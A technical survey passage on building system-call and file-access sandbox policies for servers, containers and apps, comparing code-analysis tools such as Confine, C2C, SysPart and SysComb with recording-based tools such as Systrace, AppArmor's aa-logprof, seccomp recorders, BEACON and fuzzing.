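Confine derives a system-call filter for a container. Its first version, from 2020, produced one list of system calls for the entire container. In 2023, Rostamipoor, Ghavamnia and Polychronakis extended the tool in *Confine*, adding a tighter second filter for the main program and limits on system-call arguments.

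Confine first launches the container and records which programs start within 30 seconds. It does not analyse every program file in the image, because an image can include an entire Linux distribution, and the resulting filter would block fewer than 80 calls. Confine then gets the system calls from the recorded programs' code, because recording the calls during such a short run would miss the rare ones. Nginx, for instance, has a process that deletes old files from its cache with `unlink`, but only when the cache is full. Confine can still miss a program that starts after the 30 seconds, such as a nightly clean-up job, unless the developer adds it to the list of programs.

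To find the calls, Confine analyses the source code of each glibc version once, building a call graph and recording which system calls each function can lead to. For example, `fgets`, which reads a line of text, can lead to `mmap`, `write` and `openat`, among others. For all other files, Confine needs only the compiled code. It looks up the glibc functions that each file imports and searches for any system calls that the file makes directly. This saves a lot of analysis, but it is coarser than sysfilter's method because it counts an imported function even if no reachable code calls it.

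Confine then merges all the programs' lists into the container-wide filter. To install the second filter, it replaces the main program's file with a small proxy program, which installs the filter and then starts the real program. This requires no change to the kernel, Docker or the main program itself. But the proxy starts the real program through `execve`, so the second filter has to allow that call. In three of the 27 images the team tested, the main program didn't need `execve`.

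On a kernel with 335 system calls, the container-wide filters blocked about 146 on average, and the second filter raised the number of blocked calls by 25%. For Nginx, the number rose from 159 to 204, leaving 131 calls allowed, close to the 128 that sysfilter allowed for Nginx on its own. The increase was largest for PostgreSQL, at 63%, because its image runs many small utilities during start-up. It was only 4% for the image of the programming language Julia, which starts its main program directly.

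Confine also looks for constant arguments in the calls that remain. If it can determine an argument's value at every place in the code that makes the call, the filter allows only the values it found. The kernel accepts 53 flags and signals in `clone`, for example, but the 27 containers used only three combinations of them. Confine also restricted the arguments of `ioctl`, which carries commands for all kinds of devices, in 24 containers. Of 42 known kernel flaws, the container-wide filters blocked an average of seven per container. The second filters blocked only slightly more, but the argument limits raised the average to 22.

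The evidence that the filters don't break anything is weaker. Rostamipoor and colleagues checked that each container kept running and that its logs matched those of an unfiltered copy. A container could pass both checks and still fail when someone used an unusual feature. The sample also favoured simple cases, because the team started with the 100 most popular official images and left out those that keep several applications running, those whose main program is written in Go, and those meant only as a base for other software.

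A container that runs a Perl or Python script still gets a filter that allows every system call the interpreter might make, whatever the script does. Confine also found fewer arguments to restrict in the Perl image than in any other, because many of the values come from the script.

### Leaving out what the configuration switches off

Most large programs contain code for features that a particular administrator never turns on. Removing such code, or the privileges it needs, is called debloating. In *C2C*, Ghavamnia, Palit and Polychronakis (2022) leave the code in memory and block the system calls that only the disabled features use. They argue that removing code only to give attackers fewer fragments to reuse has little benefit.

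One of their examples is the Apache web server's module for encrypted connections. The module needs `execve` only if an administrator configures it to start an external program that supplies random numbers. Ghavamnia and colleagues looked at many production Docker images and found none that used this option. Tools that ignore the configuration would still allow `execve` on every server that loads the module.

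C2C needs the program's source code. A programmer must also specify which data types store the program's settings and where the program has finished reading them.

1. During compilation, C2C maps the program's branches and marks those that depend on a setting. In Apache, one of these is the test for whether the random numbers should come from an external program.
2. It adds code to the program that records the value of each setting as the program reads its configuration.
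3. Once the configuration is complete, C2C discards the branches that these values rule out. It also discards possible targets of indirect calls if neither the start-up code nor any remaining branch takes their address.
4. It installs a filter that blocks the system calls used only by discarded code.

If C2C can't work out exactly how a setting affects a branch, it keeps the branch. In tests on ten applications with common configurations, it could block `execve` in Apache and Wget, `setuid` in Nginx and `bind` in PostgreSQL, which earlier methods had allowed.

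The filter is based on the program's configuration at launch. If an administrator enabled another feature while the program was running, the program would have to restart before it could make any additional system calls that feature needed.

Settings also show some of what the operator wants, which the code alone doesn't. If `thumbd` had an option to turn off update checks and the operator used it, C2C could treat the update code as unreachable. It would still have to allow `connect` for the crash reports unless the operator had turned those off too. The method can act only on choices that the program's developers made configurable.

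### A tighter filter after start-up

A server usually runs in two phases. During start-up it reads its configuration, opens network ports and starts worker processes. It then waits for requests and answers them in a loop. Attacks usually arrive in requests, and by then the server no longer needs some of the system calls it used during start-up. Temporal specialisation means installing a tighter filter when start-up ends. It fits seccomp well because the permissions only shrink.

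Speaker, a 2017 tool, gave containers separate filters for booting and running, but it derived them from recorded runs and required a modified kernel. In 2020, Ghavamnia and three co-authors introduced a tool for servers, often called TSP, that analyses source code instead. The user names the function where the server starts handling requests, and TSP collects the system calls reachable from it.

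*SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues, 2023) reports eleven problems in TSP, all confirmed with TSP's developers, including seven that could leave out necessary calls. In the name server Bind, the function chosen for TSP eventually returns, and the clean-up code that follows calls `epoll_ctl`. TSP did not include that code in the serving phase, so its filter blocked the call and the server terminated abruptly. TSP also ignored libraries that a server loads while running, such as Apache's encryption module, which needs 14 additional calls.

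SysPart works on program files without source code and finds the serving phase automatically. It lists all the loops in the server and its libraries, runs the server and measures how long each thread spends in each outermost loop. It treats the loop that takes the most time as the thread's main loop and installs the filter just before it. For all six servers in the study, starting the server and leaving it idle was enough to identify the main loop, because servers wait inside that loop.

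SysPart does this for every thread because an attacker who has hijacked a restricted thread could corrupt the data of an unrestricted one and make it issue the forbidden call. In the caching server Memcached, SysPart found six such loops besides the main one.

The tool next collects the system calls reachable from the main loop. It includes the code that runs after the loop ends and the clean-up functions, which TSP had missed. It resolves indirect calls much as sysfilter does, but also tracks function addresses through the processor's registers. It compares numbers of arguments too, so that a call passing two arguments isn't matched to a function that expects three.

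The table shows how many system calls each tool allowed. The TSP figures are for a version in which Rajagopalan and colleagues had fixed all but one of the problems. None of the figures include libraries loaded at run time.

| Server | sysfilter, entire run | TSP, serving phase | SysPart, serving phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind | 119 | 83 | 103 |
| Apache | 98 | 80 | 92 |
| Lighttpd | 99 | 76 | 93 |
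| Memcached | 104 | 85 | 85 |
| Nginx | 115 | 100 | 104 |
| Redis | 104 | 83 | 85 |

Rajagopalan and colleagues write that SysPart allows 8.33% more calls than TSP on average. That percentage matches a comparison using the uncorrected version of TSP and TSP's own choice of serving phase. The figures in the table give about 11%.

Across the six servers, SysPart allowed 12% fewer system calls than sysfilter, but only part of that reduction came from dividing the run into phases. SysPart's lists for everything after `main` begins were 6% longer than its lists for the serving phase, compared with 16% for the corrected TSP. SysPart gains less from phases because it resolves function pointers less precisely than TSP, which analyses source code. SysPart often has to assume that a pointer used in the main loop could lead to any function whose address the program takes, including functions meant for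 start-up. In Bind, those functions can reach 102 system calls. TSP blocked `execve` during serving in four of the six servers, while SysPart blocked it in two.

### SysComb

With TSP and SysPart, the server has to install the second filter itself, so someone must recompile the program or modify its executable file. SysComb, which Rossi and colleagues published in August 2026, leaves the program unchanged. It uses eBPF, an extended form of BPF that runs small programs inside the kernel. These programs can store data between runs and can start whenever a process reaches a particular function or makes a system call. An administrator has to load them, and SysComb needs Linux 6.6 or later.

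The developer first chooses transition points, places in the code where a thread passes from one state to another. In Nginx, one is the function `ngx_master_process_cycle`. In tracing mode, SysComb runs the application and records the system calls each thread makes in each state and the transitions between states. In enforcement mode, it allows a thread only the system calls recorded for its current state and rejects any transition that did not occur during tracing.

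SysComb offers two enforcement strategies. Suppose a server calls `bind` only during start-up and `sendto` only while serving. Under the *least-privilege* strategy, each state allows only its own calls, so the thread loses `bind` and gains `sendto` when it begins to serve. Under the *seccomp-like* strategy, each state also allows the calls of every state that can follow it. Start-up then allows both calls, and the thread only loses permissions as it proceeds. States that form a cycle therefore all allow the same calls.

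Rossi and colleagues tested nine servers, each divided into four states. The table shows how many fewer calls SysComb allowed in each state, on average, than a single list for the entire run did.

| State | Seccomp-like | Least-privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 0% | 35% |
| Waiting for connections | 12% | 48% |
| Serving a request | 21% | 22% |
| Clean-up | 76% | 76% |

The least-privilege strategy helps most before a request arrives. During serving, when the server handles untrusted data, it is hardly tighter than the seccomp-like strategy. Its advantage in the earlier states also depends on the attacker being unable to steer a hijacked thread to the next transition point, where the thread would gain the permissions of the following state. By repeating this step, an attacker could gain every permission that the seccomp-like strategy would have granted from the start.

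Rossi and colleagues tested both kinds of list on 535 samples of shellcode, the short pieces of code that attackers inject into a hijacked program. The specialised lists for serving still blocked an average of 98 more samples per server than a single list did.

The SysComb paper describes the system's overhead as comparable to seccomp's and notes that the largest added delay, 2.2 milliseconds in Bind, was only 0.68% of the request time. The web servers slowed down more relative to their response times. Nginx's 90th-percentile response time rose from 7.41 milliseconds under seccomp to 8.41 under SysComb in blocking mode, an increase of 13%. SysComb's protection is also easier to remove than a seccomp filter. An intruder with administrator rights could tamper with its eBPF programs unless another mechanism, such as AppArmor, protected them.

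Unlike TSP and SysPart, SysComb takes its lists from recorded runs. Rossi and colleagues recorded the servers' test suites, whose coverage averaged 79%. They then reran the suites with the resulting filters in force, and every server passed. This is weak evidence that the filters would work in other runs, since they allowed whatever the suites had done the first time. SysComb can also enforce lists from other tools, so a developer could use lists from code analysis instead.

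## Recording a policy from training runs

Recording avoids several problems that stop code analysis. It works for interpreters, plugins and programs that generate their own machine code, because the tool needs only the requests that reach the kernel. It also captures the actual arguments of each request, such as the full path of a file. But a recording contains only events from particular runs, and later runs may use files with different names. A person or a tool therefore has to turn the recorded events into rules that also cover similar events. This step, called generalisation, determines much of what the finished policy allows.

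### Systrace

A policy for Systrace, the tool from 2003, holds an ordered list of statements for each system call. In Provos's sample policy for a name server, one statement lets the server listen for requests on port 53 of any network interface:

```
native-bind: sockaddr match "inet-*:53" then permit
```

During a training run, Systrace handles each system call in three steps:

1. It translates the arguments into readable text. For a file name, it works out the absolute path and resolves any symbolic links, which are files that point to other files.
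2. It looks for a statement in the policy that covers the call.
3. If it finds none, it appends a statement that permits the call with exactly these arguments.

Each statement can be evaluated by itself, so adding one never requires changing the others. Later runs start from the existing policy and add only new statements.

Exact arguments fail when a program invents file names. In Provos's example, a program asks the C library for a temporary file and gets `/tmp/confJ31A69`. Systrace appends this statement, in which `fswrite` stands for all system calls that change files:

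```
fswrite: filename eq "/tmp/confJ31A69" then permit
```

The random part will differ next time, so someone has to edit the statement:

```
fswrite: filename match "/tmp/conf*" then permit
```

The edited version covers the program's future temporary files. It also covers any other file in `/tmp` whose name begins with `conf`, whichever program put it there.

Provos assumes that the program contains no malicious code and handles only benign data during training. If either assumption is false, Systrace writes the attacker's actions into the policy as permitted. The first assumption should also rule out behaviour that is merely unwanted, such as the update check in `thumbd`, because training would permit that too.

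Training also misses code that didn't run, so the program may later attempt a call that the policy doesn't cover. Systrace then pauses the program and shows the user the details of the call. The user has to work out whether it comes from a rarely used feature or from an intruder, and can add a statement to the policy, allow or deny this one call, or terminate the program. Once the user considers the policy complete, Systrace can stop asking and automatically refuse uncovered calls, returning an error to the program and logging the attempt.

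Monkey.org, a company that gave people accounts on a shared Unix machine, used Systrace to confine more than 200 users and generated policies for about 250 applications. The policies allowed an average of 71 different system calls each. Over two months, Systrace wrote about 350,000 log entries for 142 users, covering all refused calls as well as program starts and network connections. The web server's account had the most violations, as the server kept trying to run scripts that users had written. It isn't possible to tell from the log alone whether the policy was too tight or the scripts were unwelcome.

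### Building an AppArmor profile

AppArmor's standard tool for this job is `aa-genprof`. To profile `thumbd`, the operator stops the service and runs `aa-genprof thumbd` as administrator. AppArmor's *aa-genprof* (2023) and SUSE's guide describe what follows:

1. If `thumbd` has no profile yet, the tool writes a rough one with the basic permissions that most programs need.
2. It puts the profile into complain mode and writes a marker to the system log, so that it can skip older entries.
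3. The operator starts `thumbd` from another window and uses as many of its functions as possible.
4. The operator presses S. The tool reads the log from the marker onward and hands the events to a second tool, `aa-logprof`, which prompts for a decision on each one.
5. The tool reloads the extended profile, still in complain mode. The operator can exercise more functions and scan again, and only events that the profile doesn't yet cover will appear.
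6. The operator presses F, and the tool switches the profile to enforce mode.

`aa-genprof` has to stay open throughout the recording, so the machine can't restart. SUSE therefore describes a slower method for servers. The operator creates the rough profile with `aa-autodep`, switches it to complain mode with `aa-complain`, lets the program run for days or weeks, and then runs `aa-logprof` directly.

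A long recording on a live server captures more of the program's behaviour, but complain mode blocks almost nothing. If someone attacks the server during the recording, the attack can succeed, and its file accesses are logged among the legitimate ones. Provos's assumption that the recorded data is benign matters as much here as it did for Systrace.

Suppose the operator of `thumbd` has learned from the missing TIFF converter and includes a TIFF file in the test. The log might then contain these four events, shortened here to the operation, the path and the requested access:

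```
open   /srv/photos/2026/lisbon/0412.jpg    read
open   /srv/thumbs/k3Xq9a.jpg              read, write
open   /etc/group                          read
exec   /usr/bin/tiffconv                   execute
```

For each file, `aa-logprof` displays a numbered list of possible rules. According to AppArmor's *aa-logprof*, the list starts with shared sets of rules, continues with the exact path, and ends with any suggested wildcards. The tool preselects the shortest wildcard if it suggests any. For events logged in complain mode, the default answer is Allow. An operator who accepts every default will therefore permit everything the program did, and sometimes much more.

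### Exact path or wildcard

In AppArmor, `*` matches any name within one directory, and `**` also matches names in all the directories below it. Each time the operator presses G, `aa-logprof` makes the selected path more general. For the photograph, the first press gives `/srv/photos/2026/lisbon/*`, the second `/srv/photos/2026/**`, the third `/srv/photos/**` and the fourth `/srv/**`. A separate option keeps the file extension and gives `/srv/photos/2026/lisbon/*.jpg`.

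All of these rules fit the logged event, but they treat later requests differently:

| Rule for reading | Another JPEG from Lisbon | A photograph from 2027 | `/srv/backup/users.db` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/photos/2026/lisbon/0412.jpg` | refused | refused | refused |
| `/srv/photos/2026/lisbon/*.jpg` | allowed | refused | refused |
| `/srv/photos/2026/**` | allowed | refused | refused |
| `/srv/photos/**` | allowed | allowed | refused |
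| `/srv/**` | allowed | allowed | allowed |

A rule for the exact path makes `thumbd` fail on every other picture, which the operator will notice within minutes. The problem with `/srv/photos/2026/**` is harder to notice because the rule works until someone uploads the first photograph of the new year. Pressing G once too often gives a hijacked `thumbd` access to the backups, and no test of the program would reveal it. The right choice is `/srv/photos/**`, but the operator can't tell that without knowing what the directories are for.

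When the operator allows a broad rule, `aa-logprof` deletes the narrower rules that the broad rule covers. This keeps the profile short, but a later reader cannot tell which files the program opened during training and which ones the operator added by generalising.

An exact path won't work for the preview either, because `thumbd` chooses the names at random. The rule could be `/srv/thumbs/*` or `/srv/thumbs/*.jpg`. SUSE advises more caution with wildcards for writing than for reading, and the example supports this. `thumbd` serves this directory over the web, so the first rule would let an intruder add an HTML page that visitors' browsers would open. The second rule prevents that, but it will cause false denials if a later version of `thumbd` saves its previews as PNG files.

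Wildcards can also cover more than the displayed path suggests. SUSE's guide profiles `vsftpd`, an FTP server that confines itself to the directory `/srv/ftp` and then treats it as the top of the file system. When a visitor downloads a picture, `aa-logprof` displays its path as `/y2k.jpg`. The guide mentions `/**` as a possible rule for allowing access to the entire FTP area. But for any part of `vsftpd` that isn't confined to that directory, the same rule covers every file on the machine, subject only to ordinary file permissions.

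### Shared rules

`thumbd` opened `/etc/group`, the list of user groups. SUSE's guide discusses the same event for the Apache web server. The operator can allow just this file or include `abstractions/nameservice`, a ready-made set of rules that let a program look up users, groups and host names. AppArmor calls such a set an abstraction, and SUSE recommends choosing one whenever the tool suggests it. If the machine later switches to another way of looking up names, an administrator can update the abstraction once instead of fixing many profiles.

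An operator who accepts the abstraction also allows operations that never occurred in the recording. The recorded event was a read of one local file, but `thumbd` may now also look up host names on the network. The permissions can also change without a new recording when someone edits the abstraction.

A broad answer also affects the rest of the recording, because complain mode logs only what the profile would refuse. Once the operator has included the name-service rules, looking up the update server's address no longer produces a prompt. The web server also needs `network inet tcp` to deliver pages, and once the operator allows that, the connection for the update check is not logged either. Both answers are sensible, but together they hide the update check, which the operator would have wanted to find.

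### How a child program runs

The last event is the start of the converter. Here the operator chooses which profile the new program will run under:

| Answer | What the converter may do | Consequence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Inherit (`ix`) | Whatever `thumbd` may do | `thumbd` gains every permission the converter needs |
| Profile (`px`) | Whatever the converter's own profile allows | The profile also applies when a user starts the converter directly |
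| Child (`cx`) | Whatever a sub-profile inside the `thumbd` profile allows | None |
| Unconfined (`ux`) | Anything its user account may do | A hijacked `thumbd` may be able to use the converter to escape its own limits |
| Deny | Nothing, because it doesn't start | TIFF files get no previews |

The default is `px` if the converter already has a profile, and usually `ix` otherwise. The tool never preselects `ux`. With `px`, `aa-logprof` would build the converter's profile from how `thumbd` used it, and a colleague who later converted a file in their home directory would get false denials. A sub-profile avoids this. `px`, `cx` and `ux` also have capitalised versions, which remove environment variables that could change the new program's behaviour.

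An operator may not be able to tell from a program's name what it can do. In SUSE's example, `mail` starts `less` to display long messages. The recording shows only that `less` was started, so the operator has to know that `less` can itself start other programs, including `rpm`, which installs software. SUSE recommends Inherit in this case, which runs `less` under the profile for `mail`. That profile doesn't allow `rpm`, so a malicious message can't cause `less` to install anything.

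Choosing Deny during training adds an explicit `deny` rule, which applies even in complain mode and stops AppArmor from logging the attempts. If the operator presses D by mistake, part of the program breaks and the log doesn't show why. When the operator is unsure about an event, Ignore is safer because it leaves the profile unchanged.

After a second scan for the converter's own events, the profile might look like this. It leaves out the capability and network rules and the entries for the program files themselves:

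```
profile thumbd /usr/bin/thumbd {
  include <abstractions/base>
  include <abstractions/nameservice>
  /srv/photos/**         r,
  /srv/thumbs/*.jpg      rw,
  /usr/bin/tiffconv      cx,

  profile /usr/bin/tiffconv {
    include <abstractions/base>
    /srv/photos/**.tif   r,
    /srv/thumbs/*.jpg    w,
  }
}
```

### Recording a seccomp filter

A tool that records a seccomp policy has far less to generalise, because seccomp filters can't check paths. The main difficulty is separating the program's own calls from those of the software that launches it.

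The oldest method uses `strace`, a debugging tool that prints every system call a program makes. Minijail, Google's sandboxing tool for ChromeOS and Android, comes with a script that turns this output into a policy. According to Google's *Minijail tools*, the developer saves the trace to a file and passes it to the script, which prints the policy. The recommended option `-f` makes `strace` follow child processes too. The trace begins with `execve` and includes the calls that load the program's libraries. When a program loads libraries this way, Minijail by default installs its filter only after some of these calls, so the policy may not need the first few. Google also advises developers to trigger failures, because a program that aborts makes calls that a successful run does not. For the same reason, Google's *Generating Seccomp Policies*, written for the ChromeOS biometrics service, treats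 the result as a "starter policy".

The script can also use the kernel's audit log. The developer runs the program under an empty policy that logs calls instead of blocking them. The log entries don't contain arguments, so the developer adds separate audit rules for six calls whose arguments matter, such as `ioctl` and `socket`. Some of Minijail's own calls can appear under the program's name and make the policy too permissive.

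*Generate SECCOMP Profiles for Containers Using Podman and eBPF* (Rothberg, 2019) describes a recorder for containers that Rothberg developed with Divyansh Kamboj and Dan Walsh. They rejected `ptrace`, the debugging interface that `strace` uses, because it slowed programs down too much. They then tried the audit log, but when several containers were running, they couldn't tell which one an entry came from. Their final version is a hook, a program that the container software runs at a set moment. The hook follows Open Container Initiative (OCI) standards, so it works with different container tools.

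The hook runs after the container's first process exists but before that process starts its program. It attaches an eBPF program to the point where system calls enter the kernel, so it misses none of the early calls. It recognises the container's processes by their PID namespace, the separate set of process numbers that the kernel keeps for a container. If the container creates a further namespace inside its own, the hook doesn't record the processes there. It writes the policy when the container exits. Killing a server outright prevents its clean-up code from running, so the policy will lack the calls in that code.

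Rothberg recorded the command `ls /`, which lists the files in a directory, and ran it successfully under the resulting policy. He then tried `ls -l /`, which also prints details such as file sizes, and the filter stopped it. He fixed this by recording the second command with the first policy as an input file, so that the hook added the new calls to the old list. However, Kamboj and Rothberg note in *oci-seccomp-bpf-hook* that if the input policy explicitly blocks a call, the call stays blocked even if the new recording contains it.

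The Security Profiles Operator does the same job for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. An administrator marks a group of containers for recording, and the operator writes the policies after those containers have stopped. One recorder gives the containers a special seccomp profile that logs their calls. The other uses eBPF, which Kubernetes' *What's new in Security Profiles Operator v0.4.0* (2021) announced as an option. Red Hat's *Security Profiles Operator* explains that the logging recorder can't record privileged containers, because seccomp doesn't apply to them. If several copies of a container run at once, the operator can merge their policies into one that allows everything any copy did.

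The operator can also record SELinux policies. It runs the containers under a policy that allows everything and logs what a stricter one would have blocked, much like AppArmor's complain mode.

A container's filter must also allow the calls that the container software makes after installing the filter. Kubernetes' *Having fun with seccomp profiles on the edge* (2023) gives an example using `spoc`, the operator's command-line tool. The test program, written in Go, does nothing except get the system's name with `uname`. `spoc` recorded 16 calls, all but `uname` from Go's supporting code, and then added 68 for the container software, including `mount`, `setns` and `execve`. More than four-fifths of the resulting list therefore did not come from the recording. A developer can leave out the added calls with an option, but the policy must then be combined with another one before a container can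 start under it.

CNCF's *Security Profiles Operator v1* (2026) announced the operator's first stable release in June, after an outside security audit. The operator's eBPF recorder now limits how many files it records and how long their paths can be, so that a busy program doesn't exhaust the machine's memory. A recording of such a program can therefore be incomplete.

The OCI hook appears to get less attention. The bug report *oci-seccomp-bpf-hook doesn't work well*, for version 9.6 of Red Hat's Linux distribution, lists failures in the hook's own tests, including the one that records a policy and then uses it. AlmaLinux's *OCI Hook to generate seccomp json files* shows an update to version 1.2.11 in April 2025. Red Hat released a security fix, *RHSA-2026:36617* (2026), in July 2026, so at least one distributor still patches the hook. Google's instructions for the Minijail script are undated.

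### Seven developers and a small program

Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, watched seven developers to see how well they could turn a trace into a policy. All seven had used seccomp before. They had an hour to confine a 115-line C program and could use any tools and documentation they liked.

The program was a watchdog that checked every two seconds whether a port on a remote server was open and wrote the result to a log file. When the file grew beyond 200 bytes, the program renamed it and started a new one. It also reacted to signals, the short notifications that Linux sends to a process when, for example, someone presses Ctrl+C.

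Six of the seven produced a filter that worked, and all six listed the calls to allow and blocked the rest. Alhindi and Hallett had expected similar lists for such a simple program, but every list was different:

| Developer | Calls on the list | Filter installed | Notable choice or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9 | Before the main loop | Left out `exit_group` |
| P2 | 11 | Before the main loop | Also restricted some arguments |
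| P3 | 22 | Before the main loop | Added variants for other processors and C libraries |
| P5 | 26 | Before the main loop | Copied the `strace` output; left out `exit_group` |
| P6 | 11 | At the start of `main` | Matched the `strace` output to the code |
| P7 | 27 | At the start of `main` | Copied the `strace` output |

The watchdog calls `exit_group` to end itself when it can't open its log file. P1 and P5 had focused on normal operation and overlooked such cases. The published code also makes this call after Ctrl+C, so P1 and P5's filters would have interfered even with an ordinary shutdown.

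P1's list probably also lacked `rt_sigreturn`, though the paper doesn't mention this second gap. A Linux program makes this call to resume its work after handling a signal. All six lists contained the same nine calls that the main loop needs, and P1's list had only nine entries, so it had no room for any others. Without `rt_sigreturn` on the list, the first signal that the watchdog was meant to survive would have terminated it.

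P5 and P7 ran the watchdog under `strace` and allowed every call in the output. This included 15 calls that the program no longer needed after start-up, one of which starts other programs and could have let an intruder run their own. P1, P3 and P6 also used `strace`, but they tried to find out what each call was for before allowing it.

P5's copied trace was both too broad and too narrow. P5 gave the output to ChatGPT and asked for a filter, but the filtered watchdog stopped after a few rounds because the filter lacked `rename`. The first trace had missed that call because it ended before the log file reached 200 bytes. Starting from an empty file, at about 28 bytes per line, that takes around 16 seconds, so even this tiny program needed a longer recording. P5 found the cause after a hint from the researchers and took longer than anyone else who finished.

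P7 reports a rarer case. During extra tests, the filter killed the watchdog for calling `restart_syscall`, which the kernel uses to resume an interrupted wait. The call appears nowhere in the program's code, and attempts to reproduce the kill failed.

Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge that seven people are too few to estimate how common these errors are. The participants also worked from raw traces, without a tool like `aa-logprof` to propose rules, so the study can't show how well people judge proposed rules. For AppArmor and SELinux, the paper cites a 2012 usability study by Schreuders and colleagues, which found that policy complexity was among the main obstacles for users.

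## Making training runs cover more, and estimating what they miss

The developer whose filter lacked `rename` could have found the gap by recording for a few more seconds. But recording for longer doesn't help if a program makes a call only with a particular option, input or error that never occurs during the recording. Several tools therefore deliberately trigger unusual behaviour, and simple statistics can be used to estimate roughly how much they still miss.

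### Changing the environment

BEACON, the container tool by Kang and colleagues, starts the same container many times in different environments. Each environment combines a set of options for the `docker` command with a workload, the requests that clients send to the running program. An eBPF program records the container's system calls and capabilities. It starts recording only once the container's seccomp filter is in force, which excludes Docker's own setup.

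A policy that works in one environment can fail in another:

| Container | Change | Additional permissions needed | Effect if the policy lacks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | Option `--init` | `rt_sigtimedwait`, `setpgid` | The container doesn't start |
| Redis | Ordinary reads and writes | `fsync`, `fdatasync`, `fadvise64` | Redis can't save its data properly |
| Redis | Bulk reads and writes | `writev`, `shutdown`, `sync_file_range` | Bulk inserts slow down or fail |
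| Nginx | Option `--network host` | Capability `NET_BIND_SERVICE` | Nginx can't listen on port 80 |

The option `--init` adds a small helper program that forwards signals and cleans up after finished child processes. The two extra calls come from this helper, so no analysis of Redis itself would find them. In the Nginx example, the filter allows the system call `bind`, but the call still fails because a required capability is missing.

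Some options accept billions of values. BEACON starts from a random value and tries others in steps, taking longer steps when few new system calls appear and shorter ones when many do. It also avoids running every combination of environments. After recording a container with each of two options separately, it assumes that the container needs the union of the two system-call lists when both options are on. Kang and colleagues checked this on 384 combinations of a container and two changes. The union matched the actual recording in 62.5% of cases and was one call longer in the rest. This is encouraging, but all the combinations came from the same two options and two workloads.

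The paper's main result is that varied environments reveal 16.5% more system calls, a figure that averages two experiments. In one, the researchers turned on ten common Docker options for 167 images, and in the other they ran eight database and web workloads against 71 images. The average gain was 11% from the options and 22% from the workloads, but each average covers only 15 images. The abstract describes these as the top 15, so the typical gain was smaller. Across all the images tested, the options revealed at least 5% more calls for 51% of images, and the workloads did so for 39%. Even a small gain can matter, since a single missing call may stop a container from starting.

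After the runs, BEACON allows the calls that appeared in every environment and blocks those that appeared in none. For calls that appeared in only some environments, it uses two scores:

- The functionality score is the share of tested environments in which the policy allows everything the container did.
- The security score is 1 − *c*/10, where *c* is the severity, on the standard scale from 0 to 10, of the worst known kernel flaw linked to any allowed call.

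Suppose that `madvise`, which tells the kernel how a program will use its memory, appeared in two of ten environments, and that its worst flaw has a severity of 7, while no other allowed call exceeds 4. A policy with `madvise` then scores 1.0 for functionality and 0.3 for security, and one without it scores 0.8 and 0.6. An operator who requires at least 0.9 for functionality has to allow the call. If the operator also requires at least 0.5 for security, no policy qualifies, and BEACON prompts the operator for different thresholds.

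The choice about `madvise` also came up in practice, because attackers used the call to exploit Dirty COW, a kernel flaw that let a container change host files it was only supposed to read. Of 71 server images, 22 never called `madvise`, so BEACON could block it there, apparently without breaking anything. Another six called it only in some environments, so the operator has to choose whether to block it for those images.

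Both scores are crude. The security score depends only on the worst call, so a policy with one dangerous call can score the same as a policy with twenty. The functionality score gives equal weight to the default settings and to options that hardly anyone uses.

BEACON's lists are much shorter than those from code analysis. For about 80% of the 54 images that all the compared tools could handle, it allowed at least 100 fewer calls than Confine. Some of the difference may be calls that the containers need but the workloads did not trigger. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the workloads and suggest replaying an operator's real traffic where possible.

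### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program thousands of times on altered inputs and keeps the inputs that reach new code, so that it can alter them further. Programmers mainly use fuzzers to find bugs. Gelderie, Barth and colleagues (2022), in *Seccomp Filters from Fuzzing*, used one to find system calls by making every new call look like a crash:

1. Their tool collects likely command-line flags from the text in the program file and with KLEE, a symbolic execution tool. It runs the program with these flags to get a first list of system calls.
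2. The fuzzer AFL++ generates inputs. The first kilobyte of each input becomes the command line, and the program receives the rest as standard input.
3. A wrapper installs a seccomp filter that allows only the calls found so far, then starts the program. Any other call kills it.
4. AFL++ treats this as a crash and saves the input. The tool repeats the run, reads the name of the blocked call from the log, adds it to the list and resumes fuzzing.
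5. After a set time without a new call, the tool writes the final filter. It leaves out calls that only the wrapper and the fuzzer needed.

The saved inputs are a useful by-product, since a developer can rerun one to investigate why the program needs an unexpected call.

The researchers compared the results for three command-line programs with lists they had made manually by trying different features under `strace`. They set the limit in step 5 to three minutes.

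| Program | Flags found | Fuzzing time | Calls on the manual list that fuzzing missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls` | 111 | 3 minutes | none |
| `file` | 63 | 60 minutes | none |
| `diff` | 177 | 4 minutes 23 seconds | `stat`, `lstat` |

A perfect result here means only that the fuzzer found everything the researchers had thought to try. `file` took so long because it installs its own seccomp filter, which caused repeated crashes that revealed no new calls. For `diff`, Gelderie and colleagues suggest that three minutes may have been too short to test so many flags, or that the fuzzer never ran the program without arguments.

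The tool varies only the command line and standard input. Many servers get most of their input from configuration files, environment variables and messages from other programs, which the tool doesn't change. For example, it could try different flags for `thumbd`, but not different photographs.

Unlike code analysis, fuzzing finds only calls that the program can make. But it may trigger some of them with malformed inputs that no ordinary user would send, and the filter will then allow those calls too.

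### Generated tests for Android apps

Phone apps get much of their input from taps on a screen, so a test generator has to find the buttons and press them. *Mining Sandboxes* (Jamrozik et al., 2016) presents Boxmate, a tool that automatically explores an Android app this way, records which sensitive functions the app uses, and afterwards blocks the others. The resulting policy covers functions such as those for reading contacts or the phone's location, instead of system calls. For example, if a flashlight app starts reading the user's contacts after an update, the policy blocks it.

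Boxmate needed less than an hour per app. *Mining sandboxes: Are we there yet?* (Bao, Le and Lo, 2018) reports that Boxmate's original evaluation covered 12 popular apps and checked the policies against 18 typical uses, with few false alarms. That evaluation included no malicious apps.

Bao and colleagues therefore tested whether such policies detect malware. They used pairs of apps, each a harmless original and a copy with malicious code added. They derived a policy from the original, ran generated tests on the copy, and counted the copy as detected if it used a sensitive function outside the policy. In one pair, the original was a messaging app that used only one sensitive function, which displays web content. The copy also read the phone's device and subscriber numbers.

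With five test generators combined, the policies detected eight of ten malicious copies after an hour of testing per app and generator. In a larger experiment with one minute of testing, they detected 77 of 102. The best single generator, Droidbot, detected 68 of the 102. Of its 34 misses, 16 involved copies that used the same sensitive functions as the original, and in the other 18 the tests triggered no sensitive function. In the one-hour experiment, even the generator that reached the most code ran only 27% of an app's methods on average, partly because apps contain library code that they never use.

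This design can't distinguish malicious behaviour from ordinary behaviour that the tests of the original missed. Both make the copy exceed the policy, and the study counted both as detections.

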